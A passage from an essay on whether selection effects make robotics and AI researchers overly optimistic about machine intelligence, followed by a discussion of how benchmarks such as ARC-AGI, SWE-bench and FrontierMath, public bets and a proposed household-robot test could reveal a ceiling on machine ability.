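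## Does robotics lose its pessimists, and what would that show?

The engineers who keep looking for the next missing part chose robotics and stayed in it. Someone who thinks intelligent robots are impossible has little reason to spend a career trying to build one, and may never enter the field or may leave it after a few failed projects. This selection effect, as statisticians call it, would leave mostly optimists in robotics whether or not there is a ceiling, so we couldn't learn much from their agreement.

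### A class of 1,000 students

Suppose 1,000 students are choosing a career. Of these, 600 think engineers will eventually build human-level robots, and 400 think nobody ever will. If 10% of the optimists and 2% of the pessimists go into robotics, the field gains 60 optimists and 8 pessimists. So 60 of the 68 entrants, or 88%, are optimists before any of them has built a robot.

A poll of the entrants is evidence about a ceiling only if its result would probably have been different had the facts been different. In symbols,

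odds of a ceiling after the poll = odds before × P(poll | ceiling) / P(poll | no ceiling),

where P(poll | ceiling) is the probability of that poll result if there is a ceiling. The students haven't tested anything yet. Unless they had good reasons for their opinions to begin with, 88% of the entrants would be optimists in either case. The two probabilities are then equal, and the odds stay where they were.

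This changes once the entrants start work, if failure can make them less optimistic. Suppose that if there is a ceiling low enough for them to reach, half of the optimists give up hope after twenty years of failed projects. If there is no ceiling, suppose only a tenth do, out of ordinary frustration.

| After twenty years | Ceiling | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 30 | 54 |
| Pessimists | 38 | 14 |
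| Share of optimists if nobody leaves | 44% | 79% |
| Share of optimists if every pessimist leaves | 100% | 100% |

If everyone stays in the field, a poll that finds 79% optimists is evidence against a ceiling of that height. If the pessimists leave, the poll would find 100% optimists whether or not there was a ceiling, so it couldn't be evidence for either. The number of people who left still could be, because 38 would have left if there was a ceiling and only 14 if there was not.

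So the selection argument is much stronger if disappointed roboticists quit than if they stay and complain. The height of the ceiling also matters. Robots are still too clumsy to have reached human level, so if the ceiling is there, the two columns would be nearly the same even if nobody quit.

### Who goes into the field

PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* collects remarks by people who answered a survey in the early 2010s about when machines would be able to do most human professions. One respondent, Sam Freed of the University of Sussex, wrote that he wouldn't be working on human-like AI if he were not strongly optimistic about it. Another, J. Mark Bishop, suspected that the sample was too optimistic for this sort of reason. Tom Ziemke complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed such machines were possible, and some respondents did not believe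 this.

Bishop answered "never" to the question about dates, citing Dreyfus and Searle. He and Ziemke show that such a survey can reach people who reject the whole idea, although a badly designed form may not include their answer among the options.

Other respondents based their opinions on what they had seen at work. Tijn van der Zant, who builds software for robots, wrote that he had watched dozens of projects and expected human-level machines this century because development kept getting faster. Robert Wenzel attended AI conferences in the 1990s and again in 2012 and saw no significant progress in between. If experience pushes people in both directions like this, they formed their opinions at least partly after entering the field.

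Freed works on human-like AI, where it would be strange not to believe in the goal. Most jobs in robotics don't require that belief. An engineer can build a better welding arm or a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse while thinking that no machine will ever match a person. Landgrebe himself founded an AI company. We should therefore expect pessimists to be strongly filtered out of efforts to build human-level machines, but much less so out of robotics in general.

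### The gap of two decades

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, tried to estimate the size of the effect in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, using a collection of dated predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Those other researchers were in turn more optimistic than people outside AI.

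We would expect that order if optimists are drawn to AI, and the greatest optimists to AGI. But we would also expect it if the people closest to the problem understood it better and were right to expect quick success, which AI Impacts says is hard to rule out. AI Impacts also mentions wishful thinking, which can affect researchers after they join a field and so doesn't depend on who chooses to enter it.

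The numbers are also small. The statements in the collection from 2000 onwards include 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by others. The futurists were slightly more optimistic than even the AGI researchers. If that isn't chance, which it could be with only six statements, an interest in the subject may be enough to select for optimism, whether or not the people interested build anything.

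AI Impacts treats the gap between the two groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. Part of the gap arises because optimists who enter a field leave the remaining group slightly more pessimistic. In the invented class, 58% of the 932 students who don't enter robotics are optimists, compared with 60% of the whole class. Selection therefore lowers the share of optimists by 2 percentage points in the large group and raises it by 28 in the small one, which is why AI Impacts assigns most of the bias to the specialists.

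None of these data are evidence for or against a ceiling. A researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2045 and one who predicts it in 2065 disagree about the date, but both think it will happen. Correcting the first prediction for a two-decade bias would only move the date to 2065.

There may be a second filter on who speaks up. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 63 people working in or around AI when machines would reach adult human level. One chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* compares these answers with predictions experts had volunteered in print and finds Michie's group noticeably more pessimistic. The comparison relies on a single poll and depends partly on how the dates are grouped. But it makes sense that someone with an exciting date in mind is more likely to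 publish it.

Even Michie's less selected group leaned towards optimism, with 37 of the 63 expecting adult-level machines within 50 years, that is, by 2023.

### Winograd, Agre and the robotics devotees

The selection argument also depends on people leaving because they have stopped believing in the goal. Two researchers who left AI have explained their reasons at length, and neither fits this description well.

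Terry Winograd became famous for SHRDLU, a program he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences about coloured blocks on a table, and the program answered questions, moved the blocks with a simulated robot arm, and explained why it had moved them. During the 1970s he came to doubt the program's rule-based approach, which Dreyfus had attacked. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which criticised that approach at length, and he moved into studying how people use computers.

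In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), conducted in 2000, Winograd says that conversations with Dreyfus influenced this change of direction. He also says that, unlike Marvin Minsky, who ran the research at MIT, he had no faith that the intelligence of living things was similar in nature to the programs that AI researchers write. By his account, he also put other human values ahead of higher intelligence, which Minsky valued for its own sake. He later told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that he had stopped assuming he was modelling human thought and begun to ask what helps or hurts people when they use computers.

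Only the first of these reasons is about what machines can do, and it concerns one kind of program. In The Outline's *Is artificial intelligence going off the rails?*, Winograd says that the book's criticism was "not a statement about whether, in general principles, there could be an AI". He believes that nothing happens in his head that isn't physical, so somebody who reproduced the physical structure could in principle build an AI just like a person. He calls himself agnostic about whether present techniques will achieve this. So the best-known researcher to leave early AI accepts that the brain shows machine intelligence is possible in principle, and he left because of what he saw as a limit of a method.

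Philip Agre took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes how, as a student, he filled notebooks with exact accounts of his daily routines, such as washing the dishes. He concluded from these notes that AI researchers were wrong to assume that people act by making a plan and then carrying it out. He came to believe the field should start instead from people's routine dealings with familiar surroundings. He and a fellow student, David Chapman, put the idea into a program called Pengi, which played a video game by improvising from moment to moment.

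Agre thought AI was misguided and stuck, but he doesn't argue that intelligent machines are impossible. He says he moved out of computing because he had said everything he had to say by writing programs. He also came to think that Pengi shared some of the confusions he had wanted to escape, because it viewed its whole world from above, which no creature with a body can do.

His account suggests another way for a field to lose its pessimists. In the AI he knew, a result meant a working system, and researchers would answer a critic by asking for a program that did better. A critic with a different method in mind can try to build one, but a critic who has concluded that no program will ever do the job has nothing to demonstrate, and so has no result by the field's standard. In *The art of public design*, Agre (2000) recalls a computer scientist telling him, more sadly than angrily, that he was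 wasting his life now that he no longer built things.

The field was, however, quite generous to Agre despite his dissent. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and he drew his student salary through many months when he read a lot of philosophy and literary theory. The paper about Pengi became widely cited, and its style of research became one of the accepted approaches in AI. Agre wonders how much of this success came from the merits of the idea and how much from the American military's new interest in battlefield robots.

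Both men worked mostly on software. Winograd says that no real robot arm was ever connected to his program, and Pengi controlled a cartoon penguin. On robotics itself, Moravec (2003) writes in *Robots, After All* that decades without much improvement "disheartened waves of robotics devotees". He says that by 2003 people had failed for so long to build useful mobile robots that only a few dozen small research groups were still trying.

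This is the closest thing to testimony that robotics has lost its pessimists. But Moravec doesn't say how many people left or what they believed. A disheartened engineer may think that the goal is impossible, that she won't live to see it, or that she could earn more at a bank. Moravec blamed slow computers for the lack of progress, so a student who agreed with him could sensibly have left the field for twenty years and returned when computers were faster.

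### Critics who stayed

Some critics stayed in the field. Agre names Brooks among those exploring similar ideas in the mid-1980s. Brooks stayed, founded several robot companies, and still attacks the field's fashions forty years later. In a recent post on hype, he disputes that humanoids and language models are about to transform the economy, and says that earlier technologies took more than fifty years of large-scale use to do that. LeCun, who also criticizes language models, ran AI research at Meta for years.

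Their careers are good evidence that a researcher can harshly criticize current methods and keep a position in AI. But they don't count against the selection argument as a whole, because both expect machines to go far beyond what they can do now and so belong with the 60 optimists in the invented class. The argument predicts a shortage of people who think the goal is impossible, which is compatible with there being many optimists who disagree about methods.

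Doubts about current methods are the majority view. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Inside Telecom's *We’re Taking the Wrong Road to Human-Like AI, Experts Say* reports that Brooks chaired the part of the report that compares public perceptions of AI with reality.

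If the profession had filtered out everyone with doubts, its members would not have answered like this. But the question was about a limit of present methods, and a respondent who thinks scaling will fail may still be confident in her own method. The sample also matters. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies. Most academics cannot afford to train the largest models, so they have some reason to hope that progress doesn't depend only on size.

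Some AI researchers still have deeper doubts. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* re-examines a larger survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that automating all human tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2103, but a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or lower. We can't tell how many of that quarter believe in a ceiling and how many just expect the work to take longer than a human lifetime.

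### Do the optimists stay longest?

If pessimists kept dropping out, the longest-serving researchers should be the most optimistic. But the blogger Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, mentions that in the surveys he had seen, experienced researchers expected human-level AI later than newcomers did. He suggests that many newcomers are chasing a fad or quick money and will quit before they become senior. In that case, AI research loses its most extreme optimists, and those who stay are less optimistic than the group they joined with.

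Differences between older and younger researchers' views could have other explanations. Researchers may grow more cautious as they watch projects fail, and that change of mind would give their testimony some value. Or the older ones may have entered the field when AI was out of fashion and expectations were low. A single poll comparing old and young cannot distinguish between these explanations. That would require surveying the same people throughout their careers and after they leave the field.

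In a survey of machine learning researchers, those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median answer of 45 years. Those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a median of 122 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Peter, who was mainly interested in this difference, suspects that researchers want to assure their funders that success will come within a career, and to assure voters that nobody now working will lose a job. Whatever the reason, the change of wording moved the answer by 77 years, while the gap that AI Impacts found between AGI researchers and their colleagues was about 20. When wording affects the answers this much, a modest selection effect would be very hard to detect.

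Money and reputation can shape what people say without affecting who enters or leaves the field. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims about AI "may be made with at least one eye on marketing". The head of an AI company who needs to raise billions has a reason to sound confident, and so does a roboticist applying for a grant. Critics have interests too. Brooks has robots of his own to sell, and a philosopher known for saying that machines will never do something would be embarrassed to concede that they might.

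### Forecasts that were too low

If selection made experts too optimistic, they should usually predict faster progress than actually occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute has been checking this since 2025 with LEAP, a panel that makes regular predictions about AI. Its members include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments and mostly did not choose a career in AI.

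*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. So the most extreme optimism seems to come from a few people in unusual positions, not from experts in general.

The panel also allows a rough test of selection at entry. If career choice strongly filters people by optimism, economists should be less optimistic than computer scientists, because they have not staked their careers on building intelligent machines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the professions on the panel. The test is rough because economists who agree to answer questions about AI every month are probably already interested in it.

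In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the best score any AI would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model from OpenAI scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, and adds that experts and superforecasters had made the same mistake on three earlier benchmarks.

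We would expect the opposite from a panel of selected optimists. But this is a small piece of evidence. A reader of the report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the new model's five were a smaller improvement than the percentages suggest. Forecasters can also underestimate programs and overestimate robots. The household robots Moravec predicted for 2010 never came, and most of Michie's experts named dates that passed without adult-level machines. Experts seem to err in whichever direction their subject surprises them, which a fixed bias towards optimism would not produce.

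When experts and superforecasters on the panel disagreed in that survey, the experts tended to predict more progress. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters were predicting faster progress on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both groups give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. People who don't work in AI are about as optimistic as those who do, so choosing to work in AI can't explain much of the optimism.

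In the same survey, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 to rate how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale, and asked the same people again nine months later. Most hardly changed their estimates, but 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Because the members were the same both times, the change can't be due to people joining or leaving. Experts do revise their opinions in both directions, although following nine months of news about language models is a different experience from watching robots drop cups for twenty years.

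LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so these results are only tentative evidence about robotics. Selection against pessimists may be stronger or weaker in robotics than in software research.

### Where a belief comes from

Even if robotics selected so strongly that it admitted only optimists and expelled anyone who lost heart, the optimists could still be right. Nearly all geologists think that the Earth is billions of years old, and hardly anyone who thinks it is six thousand years old becomes a geologist. Nearly all homeopaths think that homeopathy works, and sceptics don't train as homeopaths. Studying who enters these professions would not show that the geologists are right and the homeopaths wrong. The evidence for the Earth's age is in the rocks, and the evidence against homeopathy is that its remedies do no better than placebos in good trials.

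At most, the selection argument shows that the roboticists' agreement is not evidence either way. It gives no reason to believe in a ceiling, so someone who began with even odds on one should still have even odds.

The argument also applies to the people who use it. Suppose that out of 1,000 philosophers, 100 think human-level machines are impossible and 900 think they are possible or have no firm view. If 5% of the first group write a book about it, and only one of the other 900 does, a reader will find five books against intelligent machines and one in favour. She might conclude that philosophers have largely settled the question, even though 90% of them don't hold the majority view on the shelf. Kurzweil's admirers could make the same mistake with a shelf of books about the Singularity. People who think the question is difficult and unresolved probably write the fewest books.

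Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that readers should judge their book by its premises, not by their motives for writing it. Roboticists deserve the same treatment. When a roboticist says she has met no barrier, we can ask what she tried, how far the robot got, and what stopped it. Her answers don't depend on why she chose the job, just as whether a driverless taxi can cross San Francisco doesn't depend on what its engineers believed when they were students.

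Selection can occur even here, because a company chooses which of its robot's attempts to film. An outsider who picks the task in advance and watches every attempt removes that selection too.

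## How could experiments reveal a ceiling, and what have they shown?

Even if a roboticist and a sceptic agree on a task in advance, testing can't settle every disagreement between them. If the sceptic claims that no machine can ever fold a shirt, one robot that folds a shirt proves her wrong. But if every robot tested fails, she may still be wrong, because a later one might succeed. Suppose a robot tries to fold sixty shirts and fails every time. A robot that succeeds in 5% of its attempts would fail sixty times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so this one is probably worse than that. But we learn very little from its failures about what a robot with better fingers could do.

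The claim that there is no ceiling anywhere is even harder to prove, because machines could match people at a million tasks and fail at the next one. A robot that folds shirts, for example, shows only that machines can do that task.

### Why a rising trend doesn't show where it will stop

Since single results settle so little, people often look at the trend. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, as METR noted about its own chart. A common formula for the S-curve shows why:

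y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where y is the level at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and t₀ is the midpoint, when y reaches half of L.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so we can ignore the 1. This leaves

y ≈ L e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt),

which is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the combined factor L e^(−kt₀). Early data can tell us the size of that factor, but not how much of it is due to L. If we double L and move the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k, the factor becomes 2L × e^(−kt₀) × ½, the same as before.

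The delay of (ln 2)/k is also the time the early curve takes to double. So if an ability initially doubles every year, doubling the ceiling delays the midpoint by only one year. The table compares a curve with a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at year 10 to one with a ceiling of 200 and a midpoint at year 11.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 200 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
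| 5 | 3.03 | 3.08 | 3.13 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 67 | 100 |
| 12 | 80 | 133 | 400 |
| 15 | 97 | 188 | 3,200 |

At year 5 the three curves are within about 3% of each other. We could not tell them apart from a single estimate as rough as METR's time horizons even at year 10, when one of them is halfway to its ceiling.

A curve that levels off is ambiguous too. A test score can't go above 100%, so the curve has to flatten as it gets close, whatever the machine could do on a harder test. If some questions are faulty, the curve will flatten at a lower score.

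### Recognising a real ceiling

Engineers have run into ceilings in other fields. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy telephone line or radio link has a maximum rate at which it can carry data almost without error. For decades the best codes fell well short of that rate. In the 1990s engineers got very close to it with codes of several designs, and nobody has passed it.

The evidence for a ceiling on machine intelligence would probably be that machines that work in quite different ways all level off at about the same point, and none get past it. If a new method broke through, the plateau was a limit of the old method. If more computing power or data broke through, it was a practical limit, and if the plateau vanished when somebody wrote a better test, it was never a limit on machines. A plateau that survived all this would be a good reason to believe in a ceiling,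 but it wouldn't be a proof, and we have no theorem that gives the level in advance, as Shannon's does for communication channels.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings*, suggest a way to measure such a plateau. In their test, Workshop World, a system has to build an object from raw materials with a limited number of actions. A program generates fresh tasks, so memorised answers don't help. It can make them harder by requiring a longer plan, adding constraints or hiding some of the rules. The system's ceiling at any time is the hardest level at which it succeeds in at least 70% of tasks, and its drift is

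(ceiling at the end − ceiling at the start) / (time between them).

A system that manages level 4 in January and level 7 in July has a drift of half a level a month. A system with zero drift has stopped getting better at hard tasks, even if it does the easy ones faster.

Truong and Truong define this ceiling relative to a system's present design and resources, and they hold the budget fixed. A drift of zero would therefore show a limit of one system. To find a glass ceiling, testers would have to measure very different systems on growing budgets and see them all stop at about the same level.

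### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet started ARC-AGI, a series of tests whose tasks are easy for people and hard for machines. He argued that we should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than by how many it already has, because enough training can give a system almost any single skill.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. A rule, such as "fill in every enclosed shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, and that at least two of them solved it without training.

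ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. People can solve all the games.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Below 10% for about five years | About 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

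*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) gives the figures for ARC-AGI-1, a test that seemed to show a plateau for five years. Language models grew enormously in that time, so more resources alone had not helped. A new method ended the plateau when OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored about 87.5% with a huge amount of computing.

Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, argues that neither scaling nor any single technical advance can produce AGI. Results on ARC-AGI-2 seemed to support this. Models of the kind that had scored higher on the first ARC-AGI test fell to between a few per cent and about 20%, and the best entry in the 2025 competition reached about 24%. Bakshi concluded that adding computing power saturates a fixed test without closing the gap in efficiency, and that the same pattern then reappears on a harder test. But scores on ARC-AGI-2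 had also passed 90% by July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency directly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains that about 500 members of the public played the games while the foundation recorded how many actions people needed to complete each level. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even on games the machines could solve. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This result is more telling than a high score alone because it contradicts the foundation's earlier expectation about the ability that Chollet considered central.

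ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Each of ARC Prize's games has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike a stranger's kitchen. Astra's result is good evidence against a low ceiling on learning unfamiliar games, but it is barely relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's claim about open environments.

### How the set-up changed the score

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same hidden games. A harness is the program that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it gets too long.

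OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its researchers had found the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 13.3% on the public games. They noticed that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score rose to 38.3%. By their estimate, the average human tester scored only 48%, because wasted actions lower the score even if the player wins.

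OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found a similar effect when it ran Astra itself. The better score also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning setting turned off. Anyone who saw only the first scores might have blamed the model for low results that the test partly caused.

Both figures are useful for different purposes. Tracking progress requires scores from the same set-up, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with the 0.50% from March. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a popular comparison wrongly set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its launch coverage.

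But a glass-ceiling argument is about every machine anyone could build, including one with a good memory, so the 99.9% counts fully against a claim that no machine could learn these games. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. That seems reasonable, since people would probably do fairly well if they could keep only their notes.

### Landgrebe and Smith on benchmarks

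Landgrebe and Smith don't accept high scores on benchmarks, the standard tests in AI research, as evidence of general ability. They argue that the tests are often flawed, that models have often seen the answers, and that companies tune their models to do well on them. They quote Goodhart's law, familiar as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to repair a fault, and the project's own automatic tests check the repair. Leading models scored about 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified results. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs. The audit also found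 that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

Remembering solutions raises a model's score, while tests that reject correct repairs lower it. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems. If no correct repair could pass the tests for any of those, a perfect programmer would pass only 418 of the 500, or 84%. The true maximum is uncertain, because some flawed tests accept some correct repairs and other problems may have flaws too. But if scores had stuck at 84%, that could easily have looked like a ceiling on machines.

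Landgrebe and Smith also mention SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that includes code the public cannot see. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. They admit that the gap is partly because the new tasks are longer and harder. On multiple-choice tests, some models could guess a wrong option that the researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

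This is a convincing case against taking scores at face value, but flawed tests can also make machines look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) as evidence that reasoning models fail on unfamiliar material. In that study, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave such models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between three pegs. The models did well with a few discs, but their performance collapsed as more were added. The models had to write out every move, however, and a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics replied that the longest answers exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A model can write a short computer program that solves the tower at any of these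 sizes.

### Results that memory cannot explain

The objection about leaked answers is much weaker when the testers keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* reports leading scores only on hidden puzzles. The protection is imperfect because testing a company's model usually means sending the puzzles to the company's servers, though a separate, fully private set avoids this. Hiding the puzzles also doesn't stop developers from training a model on thousands of similar ones. That much practice would make a score less impressive on a test of quick learning, but the model would still have had to solve puzzles it had never seen.

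FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its Tier 4 contains the hardest ones, which can take specialists weeks. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%. By then Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50, so the two figures are not for exactly the same test. The corrections explain only part of the difference, because a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the original Tier 4 even if 42% of its problems had been impossible as written.

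OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so a sceptic could still suspect a leak. A leak cannot explain how a machine helps to solve a problem that had no known solution.

The Riemann hypothesis had been such a problem since 1859. It concerns the places where a certain function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a proof-checking language.

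A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The main risk with a proof of this size is that it proves something slightly different from what people think. The checkers therefore used two separate tools to compare the final theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They also ran the proof through several checking programs written by different people in different programming languages. Anthropic had a strong interest in good news because it floated on the stock market that week, but these checks mean that nobody has to take its word for the result.

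International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to International Business Times, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a proof, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the argument.

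The proof is very strong evidence that Claude can do original mathematics with an expert's help. It doesn't show whether Claude could have found the approach without Alpöge, or how many other problems the two tried and failed to solve.

The result also doesn't refute most glass-ceiling arguments. Lucas's argument is about formulas that a given machine cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis has a proof in Lean, so a program that listed every possible Lean proof would eventually have reached it, though not in the lifetime of the universe. Landgrebe and Smith can say that mathematics has fixed rules, and that they never denied machines could do well in such domains. But the claim that machines only repeat what they have seen is now much harder to defend.

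### Predictions with a pass mark

When a result comes in, each side can usually find a reason why it doesn't count. The remedy is a pre-stated test, in which both sides agree on the task and the pass mark before anyone attempts the task.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests whose material developers cannot see during training, which testers keep renewing, and which nobody can optimise for. They do not specify a task or a pass mark. ARC-AGI-3 meets the first condition, but they could reject it because its games follow fixed rules. In the same paper, they say they are confident that nobody can design a test that detects reliability without becoming a target for optimisation. If they are right, no test could produce the evidence they predict.

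They may be too pessimistic about testing. Optimising for a test does harm when the test is only an indirect measure of what we care about, as when a school drills pupils on old exam papers, but not when the test is the job itself. If engineers spend years optimising a robot to clear up in homes it has never seen, and it succeeds, then it has the ability they wanted.

Bakshi is more specific, and makes five predictions and says what result would refute each. One is that no single technical advance will bring proportional gains in both physical and purely mental tasks within one generation of models. That prediction would be wrong if one new model, with no extra training for particular tasks, improved at both kinds of task by amounts within a factor of two of each other.

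Another prediction is that progress in connecting words to things will not carry over to reasoning about causes. Bakshi would abandon it if scores on the two correlated above 0.7 across at least ten families of models in the same year. This threshold seems badly chosen, because models with more computing power tend to do better at everything, so the scores could correlate that strongly even if neither ability helped the other. But we can make this criticism only because Bakshi gave a number, and someone who agreed with the criticism could propose a better one.

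The best-known public bet is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. In December 2024 they agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include:

- following the plot of a new film and answering questions about the characters' motives
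- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert
- turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check
- writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- making a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel Prize, with little or no human involvement.

The deadline is still more than a year away, but recent results are relevant to several of the tasks. A model that helps to produce 17 million lines of checked proof has some of the skill needed to translate proofs, although Marcus asked for a system that can take arbitrary proofs from the literature. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, and OpenAI also cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's training data ended. The Riemann proof might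 be important enough for the discovery task, but Alpöge probably contributed more than the "little or no human involvement" the task allows.

The prizes are a weak point, because people can argue for years over whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer. Brundage could also lose even if machines did seven of the tasks perfectly, because he needs eight. Whoever wins, the bet only tests what AI can do by 2027, and if it manages seven tasks by then, it might manage the eighth in 2028. The bet also leaves out physical skills, since none of the ten tasks requires a body.

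### A draft test for household robots

Tests of this kind for robots are at an early stage. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a research preview that measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. In November 2026 the three leading models scored 79, 78 and 75, though a householder would care more about whether a robot had cleaned the kitchen. Artificial Analysis was already adding harder tasks.

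The following draft uses a job that most adults can do in a home they have never visited.

| Part of the test | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | After a meal for four, clear the table, put away the leftovers, wash the dishes or load the dishwasher, and wipe the surfaces, within two hours |
| Setting | Sixty ordinary homes. An independent organiser picks them at random from a list of volunteers after the makers have handed over the robot |
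| Instructions | The householder explains the job for one minute and answers up to three questions |
| Permitted help | The robot may use remote computers. Nobody may steer it, advise it or touch it, and the organiser monitors its connections |
| Success | The robot breaks nothing and hurts nobody. Two judges who see only photographs of the kitchen, and don't know who cleaned it, both accept the result |
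| Pass mark | 54 of the 60 homes, and then 54 of another 60 |

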